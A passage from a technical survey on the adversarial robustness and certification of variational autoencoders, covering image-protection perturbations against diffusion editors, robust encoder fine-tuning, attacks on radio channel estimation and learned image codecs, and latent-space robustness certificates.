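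The perturbations carried over better between versions of Stable Diffusion. PhotoGuard's perturbations for version 1.5 disrupted edits in version 2.0 about as much as in 1.5. In *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, encoder attacks computed on versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were almost interchangeable, which suggests that these versions have nearly the same encoder. The protection may therefore still work with a new denoiser if the developer keeps the old VAE.

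A protection can change an edit without preventing harm. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) used images of synthetic people to test four protections against AI tools that fabricate nude images. PhotoGuard gave little or no protection. Only one setting of one other method worked, and only if the defender knew exactly which part of the picture the attacker would edit. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a common pixel-by-pixel score in this field, barely correlated with success in preventing the harm.

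Researchers are still looking for perturbations that last. *A Gray-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (2024) targets the parameters of the encoder's distribution instead of a sampled code. *VOID* (2026) inflates the variance of the code, whereas attacks on small VAEs did most of their damage through the mean. In its strongest test, an adversary retrained the encoder, decoder and denoiser together on the protected picture, which took about 79 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the edited pictures were still severely blurred. But for many editors, the picture's owner cannot compute such a perturbation. *MIRAGE* (2026) points out that most of the powerful editors are available only through an interface that gives no access to their weights.

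### Fine-tuning an encoder to resist perturbations

The developer of an image generator may want a VAE that ignores perturbations, although this would also disable the protections that owners add to their images. Lee, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's VAE to resist perturbations in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025). Cemgil and colleagues had already trained smooth encoders on attacked images in 2020, although Lee, Kim and colleagues call their method the first adversarial training designed for VAEs. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion's VAE poses a new difficulty, because a large denoiser already depends on its codes.

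The method changes only the encoder:

1. For a training photograph x, find a perturbation of up to 8/255 per pixel that makes the reconstruction as different from x as possible. The search measures the difference by squared error plus LPIPS, a distance between features that another network extracts from the two pictures.
2. Adjust the encoder to bring the reconstruction of the altered photograph back towards x.
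3. At the same time, penalize any change in the latent distribution of the unaltered photograph.

The penalty in the last step, which Lee and colleagues call the originality loss, is

‖μ(x) − μ₀(x)‖² + ‖ln σ²(x) − ln σ₀²(x)‖²

where μ₀ and σ₀ come from the original encoder. It keeps the codes of ordinary photographs close to those that the decoder and denoiser learned to use. Fine-tuning used 100,000 photographs and took about seven hours on four graphics cards.

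On 5,000 ordinary photographs from COCO, a standard collection, the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the reconstructions improved from 23.7 to 24.5 decibels and the Fréchet distance improved from 8.8 to 7.9, but LPIPS worsened slightly, from 0.14 to 0.15. Without the originality loss, the signal-to-noise ratio improved further, to 26.6 decibels, but the Fréchet distance worsened to 15.5 and LPIPS to 0.23. This pattern suggests blurring, which can reduce squared error while making pictures look less realistic.

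Lee and colleagues also trained a new diffusion model on each encoder's codes. The two models produced images of similar quality, with Fréchet distances of 91.3 for the fine-tuned encoder and 91.5 for the original. Training was short and both scores are poor, so this is weak evidence about a fully trained generator.

To test robustness, they edited 100 photographs protected by PhotoGuard, Mist or Glaze. Mist and Glaze are designed to prevent style imitation. The table gives the Fréchet distance between edits of protected and unprotected photographs, so a lower value means the protection had less effect.

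| Protection | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 |
| Mist | 146.1 | 60.5 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 |

The weight on the originality loss controls the trade-off between robustness and compatibility with the rest of the generator. With the weight of 0.01 that Lee and colleagues chose, reconstructions of PhotoGuard's pictures had a signal-to-noise ratio of 27.2 decibels, compared with 19.7 for the original encoder. A weight of 0.1 gave 21.8 decibels, and 0.001 gave 28.4.

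The fine-tuned encoder also resisted Nightshade, a tool that perturbs pictures so that a generator trained on them draws, for example, a car when asked for a cake. The attack rarely succeeded, even with changes of 15/255 per pixel, almost twice the limit used in fine-tuning.

However, Lee and colleagues tested both encoders on the same protected photographs and report no attack computed against the fine-tuned one. Zhao and colleagues weakened PhotoGuard and Mist with an encoder trained only on random noise, so resisting old perturbations is not good evidence that an encoder will resist new ones. Lee and colleagues also plotted how the code responds to perturbations in two random directions and found that it changes more smoothly than before fine-tuning, but random directions seldom include the ones an attacker would choose. The obvious next test is to run PhotoGuard's encoder attack on the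 fine-tuned encoder.

### Why certificates do not reach these VAEs

No published certificate appears to cover a VAE of this size. Center smoothing seems the most promising candidate, because it only requires running the model, but it would need too much noise to cover a change of 16/255 to every value in a 512 by 512 colour photograph. The photograph contains 786,432 values, so the change has an L2 norm of about 56. Center smoothing covers norms of up to about 2.8 times the standard deviation of its noise, so the noise would need a standard deviation of about 20. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, that much noise would completely hide the photograph.

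Interval bounds are better suited to a limit on how much each pixel can change. Xu and colleagues used them on image VAEs with up to 64 latent coordinates, whereas the VAE in FLUX.1 Kontext turns a photograph of this size into 65,536 numbers. Its encoder and decoder were also not trained to keep intervals narrow, so the bounds would probably be too wide to be useful.

### Estimating a radio channel

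A base station with several antennas can direct its signal at a phone only if it knows the channel, meaning how the signal will change on its way through the air. FIRE, a 2021 system by Liu and colleagues, uses a VAE to estimate the channel. According to Xu and colleagues, FIRE improved the signal-to-noise ratio of multi-antenna transmissions in a real-world testbed more than tenfold (10 decibels) over the best methods without machine learning.

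To attack a VAE in a wireless system, an attacker has to transmit a signal that mixes with the phone's own and changes as it travels, rather than edit the input directly as they would a picture. Because the attacker doesn't know the phone's signal in advance, they need a perturbation that works for many inputs. In 2023 Liu and colleagues built an attack in radio hardware and showed that VAEs in wireless systems are vulnerable in practice.

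Xu and colleagues simulated the radio attack on their own version of FIRE. The squared error of the predicted channel grew about 17-fold at a limit of 15% but much less at higher limits, which makes the 17-fold figure doubtful.

This VAE is small enough to certify with the interval training described earlier. The guarantee holds only if the attacker's signal is within the certified limit when it reaches the base station. People would notice a large change to a photograph, but nobody looks at a radio signal, so the attacker can exceed the limit by using a stronger transmitter or moving closer.

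### Spoiling a compressed picture or inflating its file

A learned image codec is closely related to a VAE. *Reconstruction Distortion of Learned Image Compression with Imperceptible Perturbations* (2023) describes how an encoder turns the image into a code, the codec rounds the code, and an arithmetic coder packs the rounded values into a file. The receiver unpacks the file and decodes the image. Training balances file size against image distortion, much as a VAE balances its KL and reconstruction terms.

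An attacker can try to spoil the decoded picture or inflate the compressed file. The first is a maximum damage attack with the rounding step included. The second exploits arithmetic coding, which uses about −log₂ p bits for a value that the codec expects with probability p. That is 1 bit for a probability of ½ and 10 bits for 1/1024. A perturbation that moves the code towards improbable values therefore makes the file larger, even if the decoded picture still looks right.

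*MALICE* (2022) increased the number of bits 40-fold on one codec, with changes to the picture too small to see. At that rate, a 100-kilobyte file would grow to 4 megabytes. A company storing or forwarding the picture would pay for the extra space and bandwidth, and comparing the decoded picture with the original might not reveal the attack. The 40-fold increase required full access to the codec, as the attacker has in the kitten scenario. The same attack was far less successful on a codec with the paper's own new architecture, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the design. Later research on both kinds of harm includes *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Image Compression Against Rate-Distortion Attacks* (2024).

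Rounding makes a codec harder to certify. A value of 0.49 rounds to 0 and a value of 0.51 rounds to 1, so an arbitrarily small shift can change the rounded code by a whole step, and rounding therefore has no Lipschitz constant. Interval arithmetic can handle rounding, since the range from 0.49 to 0.51 becomes the range from 0 to 1. It could also give an upper bound on the file size, by assuming that each coordinate takes the least probable value in its range, but nobody appears to have published such a bound.

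## What does a fragile VAE do to a guarantee stated in its latent space?

A classifier can take a VAE's latent code as its input instead of the image. Certifying the classifier on the code is attractive because the code has far fewer coordinates than the image. Such a certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer for every code within L2 distance ρ of the input's code. But an attacker changes pixels, so the certificate's usefulness depends on how far those changes move the code.

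### From a latent radius to a pixel radius

Suppose the classifier reads the encoder mean, which has Lipschitz constant b, and its prediction is certified within radius ρ in latent space. A perturbation δ of the input moves the mean by at most b‖δ‖, so the prediction can't change as long as ‖δ‖ is below ρ/b. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) prove this for a classifier smoothed with noise in the latent space, in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*. Their theorem as printed assigns the Lipschitz constant to the classifier, but the proof uses the encoder's. They call a certificate for the classifier alone "frustratingly useless", because attackers work on the input.

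With ρ = 0.5 and b = 5, the guarantee covers image perturbations with an L2 norm of up to ρ/b = 0.1. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, a perturbation of that size changes each pixel by less than one step on a 256-level scale. If b is 40, the radius falls to 0.0125. Camuto and Willetts estimated a b of 850 for a CIFAR10 encoder, which would leave a radius of about 0.0006, but an estimate of b is not enough for a guarantee. However large ρ is, a guarantee about altered images requires a proved upper bound on b.

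Rescaling the latent codes does not help. Dividing every code by 10 lowers b from 40 to 4, but it also shrinks the classifier's radius from 0.5 to 0.05.

Sampling the code reduces the guaranteed radius. Suppose a code has 10 coordinates, each with a fixed standard deviation of 0.1. For 95% of the random codes to land within 0.5 of the original mean, an attack can shift the mean by only about 0.2. With b = 5, the pixel radius then falls from 0.1 to 0.04. With 50 such coordinates, only about one code in 1,000 lands within 0.5 of the mean even without an attack. The radius shrinks further if the attacker can also raise the standard deviation.

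We can avoid this loss by feeding the mean to the classifier, or by treating the latent noise as smoothing noise and taking a majority vote over many codes. With the vote, the latent radius already allows for the noise, and the pixel radius is again ρ/b. Smoothing works directly only if the noise has the same standard deviation in every coordinate and for every input.

### What the latent ball contains

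Other latent certificates apply to image classifiers. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the same label to every image the decoder can produce from a ball of latent codes. This is meant to cover changes that a pixel norm describes badly, such as rotation or fog.

If the decoder has Lipschitz constant a, every image decoded from a latent ball of radius ρ lies within aρ of the image decoded from the ball's centre. For ρ = 0.5 and a = 5, this bound is 2.5, less than the distance of about 4.5 that can turn a 3 into a 5. For a = 50, it is 25, close to the maximum distance of 28 between two 784-pixel images, so it no longer shows that the ball holds only mild variations. The decoder might still produce only mild variations there, but *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) gives reason for doubt, because it reports attacks in which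 small changes to the latent code ruined the output of VAE decoders.

A successful proof is hard to interpret when the images decoded from a latent ball vary widely. If some codes in the ball decode to a 3 and others to a 5, the proof can succeed only if the classifier mislabels some of the images.

The set also excludes almost every small change to an image's pixels, because a code with 10 coordinates can trace at most a ten-dimensional surface in the space of 784-pixel images.

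### Learning what counts as a mild change

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) builds a perturbation set from pairs of images, each an original and an altered version. It uses a conditional VAE. The encoder takes both images and returns a distribution over codes. A separate prior network takes only the original x and returns a mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The decoder g takes a code and the original and produces the altered version. The KL term pulls the encoder's distribution towards the prior network's.

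After training, the encoder is no longer needed, and the perturbation set is

S(x) = { g( μ(x) + u · σ(x), x ) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ρ }.

The radius ρ is measured in standard deviations of the prior network, so the same ρ can allow different amounts of change for different images and models. Wong and Kolter choose ρ by encoding held-out pairs and taking the largest distance between the encoder's mean and the prior network's mean. For twelve corruptions of CIFAR10 photographs, including fog, blur and JPEG compression, this gave a radius of 28, though half of the encodings lay within 3.9.

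Randomized smoothing in the latent space certifies a classifier. For each photograph, the method draws 10,000 random vectors u, decodes each together with the original, classifies the results and takes the majority label. The formula of Cohen and colleagues then gives the certified radius. The table shows the percentage of photographs classified correctly, and the percentage also certified at each radius.

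| Standard deviation of the noise | Correct, no corruption | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8 | 34.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.22 | 94.0 | 66.1 | 15.3 | 0 |
| 3.19 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 39.4 | 0 |

The repeated 86.7 may be a copying error, since it would mean that every correctly classified photograph was also certified at 2.7. The certified radii cover the milder corruptions, such as most defocus blur and JPEG compression, but fog, frost and snow mostly lie more than 5 from the centre.

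Wong and Kolter did the same for changes in lighting, using a model that labels each pixel by material. The model labeled 30.7% of pixels correctly under ordinary lighting changes, and they could certify 12.4% of them at the radius that contains half of the encodings.

### What the guarantee assumes about the VAE

The certificate matters outside the model only if the set contains real corruptions. Wong and Kolter prove that it contains close copies of them if training goes well enough. Let D be the average squared error when the decoder reconstructs the altered image from the encoder's random codes. Any ball that holds half of those codes must contain one with an error of at most 2D, or the average would exceed D. The KL term limits how far that ball can be from the prior network's mean, so with a large enough ρ, the set contains a close copy of the altered image.

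For this argument to hold, the radius must be at least the radius that contains half the probability mass of a standard Gaussian plus the square root of twice the KL divergence. For the CIFAR10 model, with about 500 latent coordinates and an average KL divergence of 69.3, this is 22.4 + 11.8, or about 34. The chosen radius of 28 is smaller, and the certified radii are smaller still, so the theorem does not justify this particular set. The evidence for it is a measurement on test pairs, where the closest image in the set had a mean squared error of about 0.005.

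A mean squared error of 0.005 over 3,072 colour values is an L2 distance of almost 4 in the model's pixel units. The real foggy photograph is therefore near the set the guarantee covers but not in it, so the classifier could still fail on the photograph. Ruling this out would take a further certificate against pixel changes of that size.

Training also puts no limit on the error of the worst image in the ball. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error that is zero except for a spike of height h and width 2/h². Its average under a standard Gaussian is below 1/h, so a spike of height 100 adds less than 0.01 to the average. An objective made of averages can therefore look nearly perfect even if one code in the ball decodes to a very inaccurate image. On CIFAR10, the worst code that an attack found had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.029 for a random code. Some of that error is legitimate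 variety, because a blurred photograph differs from a foggy one, but the measurement doesn't show how much is decoder failure.

In 500 dimensions, smoothing noise with a standard deviation of 3.19 has a typical norm of about 71, far outside the ball of radius 28. (Wong and Kolter give the norm as about 23, which is right for a standard deviation of 1.) Most of the votes therefore come from images outside the region where anyone measured the decoder's quality.

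The vote also uses the original photograph, but a deployed classifier would receive only the foggy one. In ordinary smoothing this makes no difference, because adding noise to x + δ is the same as adding shifted noise to x. With a decoder, applying random corruptions to the foggy photograph may not produce the same images as decoding shifted noise with the clear one, so the certificate applies to the deployed classifier only if the two match.

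### Proving the label without noise

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) avoid both of smoothing's problems in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*. They join the decoder and the classifier into one network and prove that it assigns the same label to every code in the ball. The guarantee then applies to the classifier's answer on each generated image, without a vote.

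The sigmoid at the end of the decoder makes verification difficult because most verifiers handle sigmoids poorly. Wu and colleagues begin by enclosing each sigmoid curve between two straight lines. When the verifier finds a violation, they check it against the true curve, and if it is spurious, they add a bent line that rules it out and try again. The table shows how many images they certified out of 100 that the classifier had labelled correctly.

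| Variation | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, MNIST | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Rotation, MNIST | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear, MNIST | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Fog, CIFAR-10 | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These radii are small. If the code has two or more coordinates, at most 15% of codes drawn from the prior network's distribution lie within 0.5 of its mean. Part of the weakness comes from the classifier. Training it on generated images raised the share of MNIST digits certified at a radius of 0.1 from 62.4% to 86.6%.

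Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generative model. They argue that failed proofs help to find the model's faults, because each produces an image that a person can inspect. A successful proof produces none, so a decoder that draws fog badly, or hardly at all, may go unnoticed when the certificate looks best. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recommends checking the variations the model has learned as well as the counterexamples. The shear problem has since become a standard test for verifiers and appears in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

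### Certifying the encoder as well

The direct remedy for a classifier that reads latent codes is to also bound how much the encoder can increase distances. Zeng and colleagues build their encoder from layers that cannot increase distances, so b is at most 1 and the radius certified in latent space also holds in pixel space. Smoothing only the later layers cut the time to certify a CIFAR10 image from about 12 seconds to 8, but reduced performance by 1.5% to 5.9%, depending on the noise level. Their encoder is the first part of a classifier, so it avoids the loss of image quality that such tight limits cause in a VAE.

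*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) fine-tunes a pretrained image encoder so that its codes approximately form a mixture of Gaussians, which makes the classifier easier to certify. Its theorem still requires a limit on the encoder's slope around each input. Peychev and colleagues instead used smoothing to bound how far the code can move.

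One can also verify the whole chain at once. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) does this for communication systems made of an encoder, a decoder and a network that performs the receiver's task, and obtains guarantees for 44% of 600 properties. The joint proof doesn't need a separate constant for each network, but the verifier has to handle all three together.

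### Claiming less

An easier option is to state the guarantee only for images that the decoder generates. For example, *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) certifies networks on the images decoded along a line between two latent codes. This kind of guarantee requires no assumption about the encoder, but it does not cover most attacks.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, generated letters from known fonts and transformations, so they could compute the nearest valid letter to any image. They then attacked classifiers by changing each pixel by up to 0.3. The nearest valid letter to an attacked image was almost always the original, which means the perturbation pointed almost straight out of the set of valid letters. A certificate that covered only generated letters would not have covered these attacks.

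They also searched for errors among generated images by changing the latent code instead of the pixels. More training data reduced both these errors and ordinary test errors, but barely affected robustness to pixel attacks. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) likewise found no positive association between robustness to latent changes and robustness to pixel changes. A claim about generated images is therefore closer to a claim about accuracy under natural variation. This can be useful, for example for a camera in fog, but it does not protect against someone who edits pixels.

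### Finding the code by search

A trained model can also run without its encoder. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, train one VAE per digit, each with 8 latent coordinates. To classify an image, they search each VAE's latent space for the code that best explains the image, trying 8,000 random codes and then taking 50 gradient steps from the best one. Each digit's score depends on how closely its VAE can match the image, with a penalty for unusual codes, and the image is labeled with the highest-scoring digit. Kuzina and colleagues later used the decoder similarly to correct attacked codes, but started from the encoder's code.

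Leaving aside the penalty, the guarantee follows from the triangle inequality. Let d_y be the distance from the image to the nearest picture that the correct VAE can draw, and d_c the same distance for the closest rival. A perturbation δ changes each distance by at most ‖δ‖, however steep the decoder is. The label therefore stays the same as long as

‖δ‖ < (d_c − d_y) / 2.

If the distances are 3 and 5, the radius is 1. (The general formula in the paper has d_c in one place where the derivation gives its square.)

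The search keeps these distances stable, but the code it finds can still change abruptly. If an image lies halfway between two pictures that a decoder can produce, a tiny change to the image decides which picture is nearer, and the best code jumps from one to the other while both distances hardly change. Feeding the code to a separately certified classifier would therefore bring back the original problem, that a small change to the image can move the code farther than the certificate allows.

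On MNIST, the classifier was 99.0% accurate and had an average guaranteed radius of 0.69. The strongest attacks needed perturbations with a median L2 norm of 2.3, compared with 1.1 for an ordinary network. The classifier's accuracy fell to 8% when attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, but a variant that first turned every pixel black or white kept 77%.

The guarantee holds only if the search finds the nearest picture. If it misses a closer picture of a rival digit, d_c and the radius are both too large. Schott and colleagues consider such a miss unlikely in a small, smooth space, but 8,000 points in eight dimensions are only slightly more than a grid with three values per coordinate would contain. A proof would need a limit a on the decoder's slope and a much finer grid. With a = 5 and coordinates between −3 and 3, finding the minimum distance to within 0.5 would take about 3 × 10¹⁵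 points.

The amount of computation also grows with the number of classes, because every image requires a search in every VAE. In a preliminary test on CIFAR10, Schott and colleagues reached an accuracy of only 54%.
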